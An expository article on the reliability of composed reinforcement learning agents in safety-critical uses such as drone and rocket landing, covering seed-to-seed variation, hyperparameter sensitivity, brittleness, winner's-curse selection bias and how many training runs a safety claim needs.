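# Reliability of composed reinforcement learning agents in safety-critical use

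## What composed reinforcement learning agents are and what has to be shown before they are trusted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a control rule by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts the rule to make actions that score well more likely. The method became widely known through programs that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. Engineers have since tried it on drones, robots and simulated rockets, and it is a candidate for industrial plants and medical devices.

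The resulting rule is learned, not written in advance, and it is stored in the parameters of a neural network, which an engineer cannot check line by line against a specification. Anyone who wants to put such a controller in an aircraft or an insulin pump therefore needs other evidence that it is safe enough. That evidence is hard to get, partly because results can change with a random number, a setting or a gust of wind. Many learned controllers also combine many algorithmic parts inside one learner, or several learned rules that take turns, which makes the evidence harder to get.

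### A drone that lands

We can introduce the vocabulary with one example, a drone that must approach and land on a moving platform. In *Vision-Based Agile Landing on Turbulent Waters*, Angelis, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) built a controller for this task, with platforms that heave and tilt like a ship's deck.

The *state* is everything about the drone and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as the drone's position, speed and tilt, the wind, and the motion of the deck. Sensors supply only part of it. This controller receives the drone's own velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, up to 25 visual feature points from each of two successive camera images, and its own previous command. It gets no direct measurement of the deck's motion. It uses these inputs to compute an *action* about 30 times a second. Here the action is three angles (roll, pitch and yaw) and a thrust,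 which a conventional flight controller carries out.

After each action the simulator returns a *reward*, a single number. Progress towards the platform earns a little and abrupt changes of command cost a little. Close to the deck, matching its speed and tilt earns more. A landing brings a bonus that grows with the time left, and a hard collision or a flight more than 10 m from the platform brings a penalty. One attempt is an *episode*, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*, the usual score of a controller. During training the algorithm works with a discounted version,

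$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

in which a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 (0.98 for this drone) makes later rewards count for less.

The *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the controller observes to what it does. The *training procedure* is the algorithm, code, settings and simulator that together produce a policy. Angelis and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that makes actions more likely when they turned out better than expected and limits how much one update can change the policy. They trained the policy for 100 million simulated time steps, first over a motionless deck and then over one that moved more and more. They then stopped changing its parameters, and this *frozen policy* flew a real drone through more than 400 landings without retraining.

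### Two senses of "composed"

Agents can be composed in the sense that one learner contains many separately invented parts. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine*, described this as commonplace, if not expected, in the field. The standard example begins with DQN (deep Q-network), the Atari-playing algorithm. DQN trains a network to estimate the return that each possible action will bring. It stores past experience in a replay memory and learns from random samples of it, and it computes its learning targets with a periodic copy of the network so that they do not shift at every step. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined six additions to DQN in one agent:

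- Double Q-learning chooses the next action with one network and values it with the other, which reduces DQN's overestimates.
- Prioritised replay samples more often the experiences that the network predicted worst.
- Dueling networks estimate separately how good a situation is and how much better or worse each action is than the average action.
- Multi-step learning adds up several actual rewards, three in Rainbow, before it relies on the network's own estimate of the rest.
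- Distributional learning predicts the whole spread of possible returns instead of the mean alone.
- Noisy nets put adjustable random noise into the network's layers, and this noise replaces random actions as the means of exploration.

Combining the parts can require changing them. For instance, once the agent predicts a distribution, the old measure of which experiences it "predicted worst" no longer matches what the network minimises, so Hessel and colleagues replaced it. Each part also adds its own settings. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) count 16 for DQN and 25 for Rainbow. The name "Rainbow" is also used for different agents. The version in the software library of Castro and colleagues contains only three of the six additions (multi-step learning, prioritised replay and distributional learning), so evidence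 about one version may not apply to the other.

A system can also be composed of several policies trained separately. Polvara, Patacchiola and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Quadrotor Landing using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a drone two DQN networks. One moved the drone sideways at a fixed height until it was over a ground marker, then triggered the other, which controlled the descent. They had also tried a single network for both jobs, but it did not converge to a stable policy.

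If the landing drone is built this way, an approach policy flies it to a point 5 m above the pad and hands over to a landing policy. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023) specifies each such policy by the set of conditions from which it may start, the set of conditions at which it stops, and a time limit. If the approach policy may exit within 2 m of the handover point at any speed below 1 m/s, but the landing policy was trained only on starts below 0.5 m/s, both can meet their specifications and the drone can still miss the pad. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to run the trained first policy many times in simulation, store the states in which it succeeded, and train the second policy from starting states drawn at random from that store.

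Some systems divide up training or control but have only one learned policy, so they are not multi-policy systems. *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* (Chowdhury and Joshi, 2026) trains a single network on far approach, then soft descent, then the whole landing task, and that same network flies the simulated rocket. *WaveLander* (2026) uses a learned policy only for vertical landing decisions and leaves stabilisation to a conventional controller. *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck* (Shankar, Prachand and colleagues, 2026) pairs one learned policy with a safety filter that aborts the drone's descent and retries.

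The two senses of "composed" matter at different times. Much of Rainbow, such as the replay memory, is used only during training, after which a single network remains. When an aircraft's controller switches between policies, the handover is still part of the system in use and can go wrong on any flight.

### Three weaknesses

People often use "unreliable" for three separate things.

*Run-to-run variation* is the spread of results over training runs that differ only in their *seed*, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure it as the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs' scores, divided by the full range of scores on the task. In their experiments, about 30% of PPO runs failed on pendulum-swingup, a task in which the controller has to swing a pendulum upright. All the runs used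 the same settings and task, so neither tuning nor changed conditions can explain the failures. Scores may also understate the variation, since two landing policies with equal returns might follow quite different paths. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore compares what policies from different runs do in the same states.

*Hyperparameter sensitivity* is the degree to which performance depends on tuning the settings afresh for each task. Hyperparameters are the settings that someone chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Adkins and colleagues define the sensitivity of an algorithm over a set of tasks $E$ as

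$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\max_{h}\Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_{h}\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\Gamma(e,h),$$

where $\Gamma(e,h)$ is the average score of setting $h$ on task $e$, rescaled so that tasks are comparable. The first term is the result of separate tuning for every task, and the second is the result of the best single setting for all of them. If separate tuning gives 0.9 on each of two tasks and the best shared setting gives 0.9 and 0.4, then $\Phi = 0.9 - 0.65 = 0.25$.

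Adkins and colleagues tried 625 PPO settings on two simulated bodies, Halfcheetah and Swimmer. One setting came near the top on Halfcheetah but did poorly on Swimmer. Each score was a mean over many seeds, and each agent was scored on the task it trained on, so neither seed variation nor a change of task explains the difference. Another setting reached the top quarter on both bodies, and $\Phi$ counts only the loss that remains after the best such compromise. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a related but narrower tool, the sensitivity curve, which plots performance against a single hyperparameter. If the curve is steep, it may be difficult to fix a full specification for deployment.

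*Brittleness* is a large loss of performance or safety after a small change in operating conditions or inputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case in the video game Pong. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the two are usually at a similar height, and trained agents learn to use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. If the opponent instead stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, the game is no harder for a person, but the same network, without any retraining or retuning, plays worse. A landing drone could learn a similar shortcut, such as relying on a shadow that always lay on the same side of the pad in the simulator.

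### The procedure and the frozen policy

Run-to-run variation and hyperparameter sensitivity are properties of a training procedure, while brittleness is a property of a frozen policy. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) divides its measures accordingly, with one group for variability across training runs and another for variability across repeated trials of one fixed policy.

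The probability that policy $\pi$ fails in one landing under stated conditions is $p(\pi)$. A claim about the procedure might be that at least 95% of training runs yield a policy with $p(\pi)$ below 1 in 10,000. A claim about a frozen policy might be that its $p(\pi)$ is below 1 in 10,000. Neither claim implies the other, because a good procedure sometimes yields a bad policy and a poor one can yield an excellent policy by luck.

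Published results mix claims about a single trained policy with claims about a training procedure. Chowdhury and Joshi tested one frozen rocket policy in 100,000 simulated episodes and report 96.656% success, with a 95% confidence interval from 96.543% to 96.766%. They note that the interval reflects only the finite number of test episodes, not the variation between independently trained policies. A policy from a second training run could have a success rate well outside it. Angelis and colleagues trained five policies with different seeds for each of two variants of their method and report mean success in simulation of 74.21% and 63.08%. Those averages describe the training procedure rather than any single policy. For the real drone flights on their motion rig, they used one trained policy, so those results describe that policy.

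When every aircraft in a fleet carries a copy of the same frozen policy, whether the fleet may fly depends on the claim about that policy. The training procedure matters again whenever engineers retrain, for example for a heavier payload or a corrected simulator, because the old test results do not apply to the new policy. How well tests detect failed training runs also matters. If 30% of runs fail, engineers lose only computing time when the failures are obvious, but a policy from a failed run may end up in the aircraft when they are hard to detect.

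### What safety-critical use demands

A use is safety-critical if a failure can kill or injure people or destroy something of great value. To approve a controller, the assessor (a regulator or independent engineer) needs its failure rate per landing or per hour of flight and a limit to compare that rate with.

A failure rate means little without a definition of failure. Chowdhury and Joshi count a touchdown as successful if the rocket is close enough to the centre of the pad and slow enough. The rule does not limit tilt, and the most tilted "success" leaned by 50.71°. They warn that their figure is not a rate of upright landings. In 358 landings on a moving rig, the drone of Angelis and colleagues met all touchdown criteria less than 60% of the time, mostly because of tilt. A looser count of the same landings, which includes those where the drone stayed on the platform, gives a success rate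 of 96% to 98%.

The assessor also needs the *operating domain*, the stated range of conditions in which the controller may be used. The rocket's 96.656% success rate is an average over a mixture of simulated weather, about 15% calm and the rest spread evenly over all severities. Success was 98.84% in the calm episodes, 88.07% in the most severe fifth of the scale, and 68.10% in the strongest mean winds. The same frozen policy would fail at a different rate at a stormier site. The weather ranges were engineering choices, not flight measurements, so this average has not yet been linked to any real launch site.

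The evidence also has to be checkable. At a minimum, an assessor should be able to identify the exact frozen parameters, see the failure rule and the distribution of test conditions, and recount the outcomes, including timeouts. Engineers usually organise this material in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Why average return is not a safety measure

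Research papers mostly report average return, which can be high even for a policy that sometimes crashes. In an invented example, a careful landing policy scores 90 points on every flight, while a fast one scores 100 but crashes once in 1,000 flights and then scores −100. The fast policy ranks higher, with an average of 99.8. The crash penalty would have to be almost 10,000 points to reverse the ranking. Actual penalties can be far smaller. In Chowdhury and Joshi's reward function, before a common rescaling, the penalty for a failed touchdown is between 15 and 51 points, and a successful one earns at most 55.

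Rare failures barely change an agent's average return. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even if each fall reduced its episode's return to zero, the average would drop by less than a thousandth of one percent. Counting falls directly is better but slow, because a 95% chance of seeing even one takes over 300,000 random episodes, more than the training itself used. The paper also compared 50 policies saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36, although their true failure rates differed.

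Chan and colleagues propose measuring the mean return of the worst few percent of trials. This is an improvement, and they found that the algorithms with the best median score were not always the most reliable. The measure still would not help much with the humanoid, because the worst 5% of its 110,000 episodes is 5,500 episodes, and only about one of those includes a fall.

Return can also rise during training while the true measure of the task gets worse, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. The textbook adds that a policy may appear robust only because its tests repeated the training scenario.

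Several kinds of evidence can help show whether a composed agent is reliable. Repeating training with different seeds and varying the settings and components tests the training procedure. Calculations show how the reliabilities of joined policies combine. Mathematical proofs and simulated stress tests apply to one frozen policy. A run-time monitor, which is a separate and simpler component, can override that policy near a safety limit. Trials on real aircraft and plants test the simulator as much as the controller. Safety cases collect these results for the assessor.

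## Experiments that repeat training with different seeds

Repeating training with different seeds shows how often a training procedure fails and how much its results vary when it works. It is less obvious how this applies to a single frozen policy, and an engineer might argue that it doesn't, as long as the team keeps a policy from a good run.

### Why identical set-ups diverge

Suppose two training runs for the landing drone use the same code, settings and simulator but different seeds. The runs begin with different random weights in their networks and then go through different experiences. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* compares these two sources of difference to nature and nurture.

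Experience matters more in reinforcement learning than in most machine learning because the agent generates its own training data. Two drones trained with different seeds therefore learn from different flights, unlike two image classifiers, which would still train on the same pictures. If one drone happens to drift left in its early attempts, it collects experience of the left side of the deck, gets better at landing there, and so flies there more often. If the other drifts right, the two networks will soon have learned from largely different data.

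Value estimates can widen the gap. DQN and many other algorithms compute the learning targets for their network partly from its own estimates of return. In DQN, the target for an action is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, and $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated return of action $a'$ in that state. If the estimate for $s'$ is too high, the target is too high as well, and the error passes to the states that lead to $s'$. New data can correct the error, but only for actions that the agent actually tries.

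*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows what can happen when part of a problem is left unexplored, using a toy problem with a single state. The action is any number between −5 and 5, and the reward peaks at −2 and at 2. The stored data covered only actions between −3 and 0, and the agent could not collect more. With little randomness in its actions, the agent settled correctly on the peak at −2. With slightly more, its policy also included actions far from the data, where the network greatly overestimated the returns. The policy then moved towards those actions and away from the real peak. The experiment varied the amount of randomness, not the seed, but an unlucky seed can also leave part of the problem unexplored.

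Exploration is random. DQN, for instance, begins by choosing all its actions at random and then relies more and more on its value estimates. An agent that happens to land well early in one run can learn from that landing, while in another run it may train for a long time without one.

Hardware also contributes to the variation between training runs. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of a sum can change its value. In standard double precision, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, but $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums over many parallel units and may combine the pieces in a different order each time. These differences are tiny, but *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a paper on image generators, cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit of a network's initial parameters led to a vastly different final model. Robot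 simulators that run on GPUs have the same problem. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) warns that a fixed seed does not make results from one such simulator, Isaac Gym, perfectly reproducible on another machine.

*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) isolated some of the sources of randomness in training. With every source controlled, five training runs gave identical learning curves. When the GPU was the only uncontrolled source, the runs barely differed at first, but small errors compounded as training went on.

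Engineers can make training repeatable with enough care. In *GzDRL* (2026), a training system built on the robot simulator Gazebo, five runs of a hovering task with the same seed ended with identical parameters. Five runs with different seeds had a mean final return of 18.08 and a standard deviation of 1.27, about 7% of the mean. A fixed seed lets a team rebuild the same policy for an investigation, but it does not make the procedure more reliable, since training with another seed may still fail.

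### One hundred runs per task

In the most thorough measurement so far, Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO and SAC on 59 simulated control tasks, such as walking, reaching and balancing. SAC (soft actor-critic) is an algorithm that reuses stored experience and rewards some randomness in the agent's actions. They ran each algorithm 100 times per task, with 10 million steps per run for PPO and 1 million for SAC. They scored each run by its average return over all episodes, including the early ones.

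For each task they then compute their percentile measure of run-to-run variation, IPR-90:

$$\text{IPR-90} = \frac{U^{(95)} - U^{(5)}}{M - m} \times 100\%,$$

where $U^{(x)}$ is the $x$-th percentile of the runs' scores, and $m$ and $M$ are the lowest and highest scores for the task. On 48 of the tasks, $m$ is 0 and $M$ is 1,000 by design. For the other 11, Tanaka and Mahmood took the lowest and highest returns that they observed. If the 5th percentile is 300 and the 95th is 700 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, IPR-90 is 40%. As a yardstick they suggest 5%, the largest value in their repeated training of ordinary supervised networks.

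They prefer percentiles to the standard deviation because only about 32% of their results passed a statistical test for a normal distribution. The clearest case is pendulum-swingup, where about 30% of PPO runs failed. The failed runs scored below the band of one standard deviation around the mean.

If 70 runs score 800 and 30 score 0, the mean is 560 and the standard deviation is 367. A band of one standard deviation either side of the mean runs from 193 to 927 and excludes every failed run. Many papers instead plot the standard error, which is 37 here, and the resulting band from 523 to 597 contains no runs at all. The standard error measures how precisely the experiment located the mean, and it shrinks as the number of runs grows, whatever the share of failures. IPR-90 for these numbers is 80%.

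Tanaka and Mahmood then added TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2, two algorithms that learn a model of the task and plan with it. They compared all four algorithms on the 48 tasks with a common scale. The table gives averages over tasks, as percentages of the scale. In each pair, the first number covers all of training and the second covers only the last 100,000 steps.

| Algorithm | Steps per run | Median score | 5th-percentile score | IPR-90 |
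|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 28.9 / 30.5 | 20.6 / 21.1 | 29.3 / 33.4 |
| SAC | 1 million | 26.4 / 32.1 | 22.2 / 25.9 | 19.9 / 25.3 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 39.8 / 48.6 | 33.7 / 41.6 | 12.0 / 10.5 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 40.7 / 50.2 | 32.6 / 38.7 | 18.2 / 17.5 |

The second numbers matter because an average over all of training mixes how fast an agent learns with how well it performs once trained. For PPO and SAC, the spread between runs grew towards the end of training, whereas it would have shrunk if the slow runs had simply caught up.

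A small spread can also mean that a procedure always fails, so the IPR-90 averages leave out 27 tasks on which at least one algorithm scored below 200 out of 1,000 even in its 95th-percentile run. TD-MPC had the smallest spread of the four algorithms, but it fell below that mark on 17 of the 48 tasks. On the tasks it did learn, its spread was still about twice the 5% yardstick.

The spread of results across seeds depends on the algorithm and can also depend on details of the network. Tanaka and Mahmood also tried two ways of rescaling the signals inside the networks. Both reduced the spread for PPO, especially in combination, but the spread for SAC generally stayed the same or grew. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a change that makes one algorithm more consistent will do the same for another.

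### DQN against Rainbow

A multi-component agent could be more or less consistent than the simpler agent it builds on, because each added part might correct a weakness that makes runs fail or introduce a new one. Tanaka and Mahmood tested this with DQN and Rainbow on five Atari games, again with 100 runs per game, each 50 million steps long.

Rainbow's median score over all of training was 56.7% of the scale, against 23.2% for DQN, and its 5th-percentile score (48.8%) was well above DQN's 95th (28.4%). The spread between runs was similar, with an IPR-90 of 14.3% for Rainbow and 17.4% for DQN. Over the last 500,000 steps, Rainbow had a median of 71.8% and a spread of 20.8%, while DQN had a median of 20.9% and a spread of 23.6%. The parts Rainbow adds to DQN raised the scores of both good and bad runs but narrowed the gap between them only slightly.

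Rainbow is the better choice of the two, since a poor run of Rainbow beats a good run of DQN. Its spread is also smaller relative to its median, at about a quarter compared with three quarters for DQN. Each run still needs to be checked, even with Rainbow's higher scores. The comparison covers only five games and cannot show which of Rainbow's parts affect the spread.

All these results measure return in simulation, and Tanaka and Mahmood did not count safety violations. They scored agents during training, while the parameters were still changing, so the figures are not test results for frozen policies. IPR-90 also excludes the worst 5% of runs by design, so it could still look excellent if 4% of runs produced a dangerous policy.

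### Safety costs and a clinical case

The experiment in *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to safety. CRAX is a set of simulated robot tasks that return a cost as well as a reward. The agent incurs cost when, for example, it enters a hazard zone or exceeds a speed limit, and the cost per episode should stay below 25. The researchers tested PPO and seven algorithms designed to keep cost within a limit, using eight tasks with 20 seeds each. They trained every run for 500 million steps, then scored its final policy on 128 test episodes.

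Tomilin and colleagues measured how precisely a few training runs with different seeds estimate the average result. They took half the width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the mean and averaged it over tasks, algorithms, reward and cost. This figure was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it fell slowly after that. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on two navigation tasks but about 30% on three others, including one in which a six-legged robot must walk without using certain legs. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 seeds because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

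On two tasks, three runs gave a misleadingly narrow interval, and the experimenters could not have detected this from the interval alone. In Reacher Reach, a two-jointed arm must reach a target without touching hazards, and in Point Push, a robot must push a block to a goal. On both tasks, the first three runs happened to agree and later ones did not, so the interval from three runs was narrower than the interval from 20.

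More seeds give a better estimate of the mean cost, but the mean can be within the limit even when some policies exceed it. If 19 policies each have a cost of 15 and one has a cost of 150, the mean is 21.75, which is below a limit of 25. For a safety decision, the number of runs that exceed the limit is more informative than the mean.

A safety measure can vary more than the headline score, as a medical example shows. In *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, Yuan (2026) trained a policy for early cancer trials, in which doctors look for the highest dose with acceptable toxicity. After each group of three patients, the policy lowers, keeps or raises the dose. At the end of the trial, a separate, fixed statistical rule picks the recommended dose. Yuan trained the policy with PPO on simulated trials and tested each trained policy on 5,000 new ones.

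In one setting, the reward included a penalty for each severe side effect, and policies trained with five different seeds led to the correct dose in 53.8% to 58.1% of trials. The sampling error of a test with 5,000 trials is about 0.7 percentage points, so most of the difference came from training. On average, 17.7% of patients received a dose above the safe limit, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points between seeds. A lower learning rate left the spread in accuracy unchanged at 1.7 points but doubled the spread in overdosing to 5.5 points.

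Without the penalty, and at the original learning rate, the five policies had nearly the same accuracy (59.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points). But the share of patients given a dose above the safe limit varied much more (35.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points). Measuring only accuracy would have missed this effect of the seed. Conventional trial designs follow written rules, so their results don't depend on a training seed. In the same simulations, four of these designs found the correct dose in about 59% of trials and gave 27% to 29% of patients too high a dose. Five seeds are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, and the simulations involved no real patients.

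### How many runs are enough

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts two well-known studies of variation between training runs. In 2018 Henderson and colleagues held all hyperparameters fixed on simulated robot tasks, varied only the seed, and got learning curves that did not overlap. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues found that comparisons based on five runs per Atari game could show an improvement from a useless change more than half the time. They proposed the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. This is sensible for ranking algorithms but dangerous for assessing safety, because if 20% of runs fail, the method drops all of them with the worst quarter.

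The arithmetic for failures is simple if the runs are independent. If a share $q$ of runs fails, the probability that $n$ runs all succeed is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If 30% of training runs fail ($q = 0.3$), as for PPO on the pendulum task, a team that trains three times has a 34% chance of seeing no failures and so missing the defect. That chance falls to 17% with five runs and 4% with nine.

To claim with 95% confidence that the training procedure succeeds in at least 95% of runs, we need 59 successes in 59 runs. If the true success rate were 95%, the probability that all 59 runs succeed would be $0.95^{59} = 0.048$, which is below the 0.05 that 95% confidence allows. With 58 runs, the probability would be just above 0.05. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers.

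| Runs, all successful | Share of successful runs supported at 95% confidence | Chance of this result if 30% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | at least 37% | 0.34 |
| 5 | at least 55% | 0.17 |
| 10 | at least 74% | 0.03 |
| 20 | at least 86% | 0.0008 |
| 59 | at least 95% | below 0.000001 |
| 299 | at least 99% | practically 0 |

If the plan allows one failure, the team needs 93 runs to support the 95% claim. It has to fix the number of runs and the definition of success beforehand, because otherwise it can keep adding runs until the results support the claim. It also needs a test that can detect a failed run. If success means fewer than one crash in 10,000 landings, each of the 59 policies needs a very long test of its own. The claim covers only variation between seeds, because changing the learning rate or correcting the simulator makes a different training procedure.

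Whether 59 runs are practical depends on the simulator. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO for 500 million steps on the arm-reaching task in 13 minutes with one data-centre GPU, so 59 such runs would take about 13 hours. Training from camera images can take far longer, and 59 runs on a physical robot are usually impractical.

### Keeping one good run

An engineer might object that these results don't matter to the people on board, because only one policy goes into the aircraft. The team can train 20 policies, keep the best and delete the others.

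There is a lot to this. We can test a frozen policy directly, and its failure rate does not depend on how its siblings turned out. Even a poor procedure soon yields something usable: if 30% of runs fail, four runs produce at least one success with probability 0.99. Engineers already work this way. Kawachi (2025), in *Quantifying and Visualizing Sim-to-Real Gaps*, trained neural controllers for a small two-wheeled balancing robot and found that a few reruns were enough to filter out the unstable ones. (The training used a known model of the robot's motion, not reinforcement learning.)

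Some selection is also unavoidable within a single run, because the policy changes throughout training and the team has to choose which version to keep. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the last version can be considerably worse than the best one from the same run, and that choosing by separate validation tests finds a good version more reliably. Such selection is acceptable, but it is harder to settle what the team may then claim about the policy.

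Selection inflates scores. Suppose 20 policies all have a true success rate of 98%, and the team tests each on 100 episodes. One policy gets a perfect score with probability $0.98^{100} = 0.13$, so at least one of the 20 does with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.98^{100})^{20} = 0.94.$$

The team will almost certainly have a policy that passes every test but fails once in 50 flights. The usual confidence calculation is also invalid here, because it assumes a single policy chosen in advance. For such a policy, 100 successes in 100 episodes would support a success rate of at least 97% with 95% confidence, because a policy with a 97% success rate passes that test only about 5% of the time. With 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 62%.

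Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for it, derived for language models but based on general statistics. If $h^2$ is the fraction of a measured lead that is real on average, $\sigma$ is the spread of the measured scores, and $\kappa$ is the expected lead of the best of $K$ candidates in units of $\sigma$, the winner's score is too high by

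$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa.$$

For 20 candidates with normally distributed scores, $\kappa$ is about 1.87. If the measured scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and half of any lead is real, the winner will score about 7.5 points above the average policy but will be only about 3.7 points better.

A team can easily correct this bias by testing the chosen policy again on new episodes and reporting only the new result. But new episodes from the same simulator cannot correct the simulator's errors, and the policy may have scored best because it exploits them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a similar problem in decision rules that researchers optimise and then evaluate with statistical models. Even training the evaluation model on separate data was not enough to rule out spurious gains.

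Kawachi compared two versions of the controller that were trained with different objectives and reached nearly the same training loss. The version without a constraint from real measurements recovered its balance faster in simulation, but on the real robot it wobbled about five times a second, while the constrained version did not. Choosing by recovery time in simulation would therefore have selected the worse controller.

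Policies with equal scores can also differ in ways that appear only outside the test conditions. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 policies for a simulated taxi that must complete five passenger trips before it runs out of fuel. The policies learned by imitating the same optimal examples, and only the seed differed. They then analyzed the policies with a model checker, a program that computes every state a policy can reach and the exact probability of each outcome. They found that 82 of the policies behaved identically and were certain to complete all five trips.

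When tested on seven trips instead, five of these policies completed them with probabilities of 0, 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.94. No test on the original task, however long, could have distinguished these policies. They all learned by imitation from the same data, which removes one cause of variation, so reinforcement learning could well produce larger differences. The team should therefore test its candidates over the whole operating domain, and somewhat beyond it, before deleting any. The spare policies may even be useful, since a majority vote among the five always completed seven trips, although it never completed eight.

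Tests on real hardware have the opposite problem, because they are short and noisy. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), four policies trained by imitation on the same 50 demonstrations with different seeds succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 attempts on a real robot arm. Part of the best policy's lead may be luck, because the same policy can score differently each time it is tested. For another type of policy in the same experiments, scores varied between seeds no more than would be expected by chance.

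Finally, each time the team retrains, the quality of the new policy again depends on chance. Reusing the old seed doesn't prevent this, because the same random numbers are applied to different data. On the robot arm, no seed was consistently better across different amounts of training data. If 30% of runs fail and a product goes through five updates with one training run each, the chance that all five succeed is again 0.17. The procedure's failure rate then determines how often the tests must catch a bad policy. The objection fails altogether for an agent that keeps learning after delivery, since each copy becomes a separate training run.

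Variation between seeds also makes it hard to tell whether a change helped. If an engineer alters the reward, retrains once and sees fewer hard landings, the cause may be the new reward or the seed. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore tries to make separate runs behave alike. Its method applies to algorithms that choose actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the estimated return and the "temperature" $\alpha$ sets the amount of randomness. The method uses a constant $\kappa$ (unrelated to the one above). If two runs share a temperature of at least $1/\kappa$ times the largest difference between their $Q$ values in a state, their policies in that state differ by at most $2\kappa$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure.

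A single run cannot use the estimates from other runs, so the method trains two value networks within each run and uses their disagreement in place of disagreement between runs. Where the two networks disagree, the agent acts more randomly and does not settle on one behavior early.

On 18 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each, this reduced the divergence between runs about a hundredfold. The spread of returns also fell by up to half in one of the two algorithms tested, but not in the other, a version of SAC. The strongest settings reduced the return by roughly 5% in the first algorithm and by more than 10% in SAC. More consistent training would make an old policy's record a better guide to its replacement, but new tests would still be necessary. The divergence is an average over the states the policies usually visit, so two policies that behave alike there may still react differently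 to a rare gust.

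## Experiments that vary the settings and the components

In a seed experiment, researchers change only the random seed and keep every setting fixed. With other settings, 5% of runs might have failed instead of 30%. Researchers therefore also vary the hyperparameter values and which components the learner includes.

### Why one setting at a time is not enough

Each part of a multi-component agent adds its own settings. Adkins and colleagues count 25 hyperparameters for Rainbow, of which 16 come from DQN, four from prioritised replay, three from distributional learning, one from multi-step learning and one from a change of optimiser (the rule that uses errors to update the network's parameters). This count excludes the size and shape of the network. PPO, which looks like a single method, has 24 by the same count, and DreamerV3, a 2023 agent that learns a model of its task, has 41.

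A grid with two values for each of 25 settings has $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, combinations. With three values each, it has $3^{25}$, or about 850 billion. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO on a simple arm task in 13 minutes per run. At that speed, one GPU would take about 830 years to run the two-value grid with one seed per combination. A full Rainbow run on one Atari game took much longer, about ten days.

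Hessel and colleagues therefore started with the values from the papers that introduced each part and tuned the most sensitive settings by "manual coordinate descent", which means trying several values for one setting, keeping the best and moving on to the next. For multi-step learning, for example, they compared sums of one, three and five rewards. With three values for each of 25 settings, one pass takes only 51 runs.

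The shortcut fails when the best value of one setting depends on another. Suppose the landing drone gets these scores (the numbers are invented):

| | Small batch | Large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 60 | 50 |
| High learning rate | 40 | 90 |

An engineer starts with a score of 60. Changing only the learning rate lowers it to 40, and changing only the batch size lowers it to 50. Because each change makes the score worse, the engineer keeps the original settings and never discovers that changing both would give 90.

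In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) found that the better loss for DQN depended on the optimiser. The loss is the measure of prediction error that the network learns to reduce, and the squared error penalises large errors more heavily than the Huber loss does. The Huber loss tended to work better with RMSProp, the original DQN's optimiser, while the squared error tended to work better with Adam, a newer one. Across 60 Atari games, Adam with the squared error was far better overall than the original pair. Anyone who had tested the loss alone, under RMSProp, would have kept the Huber loss and missed this better combination.

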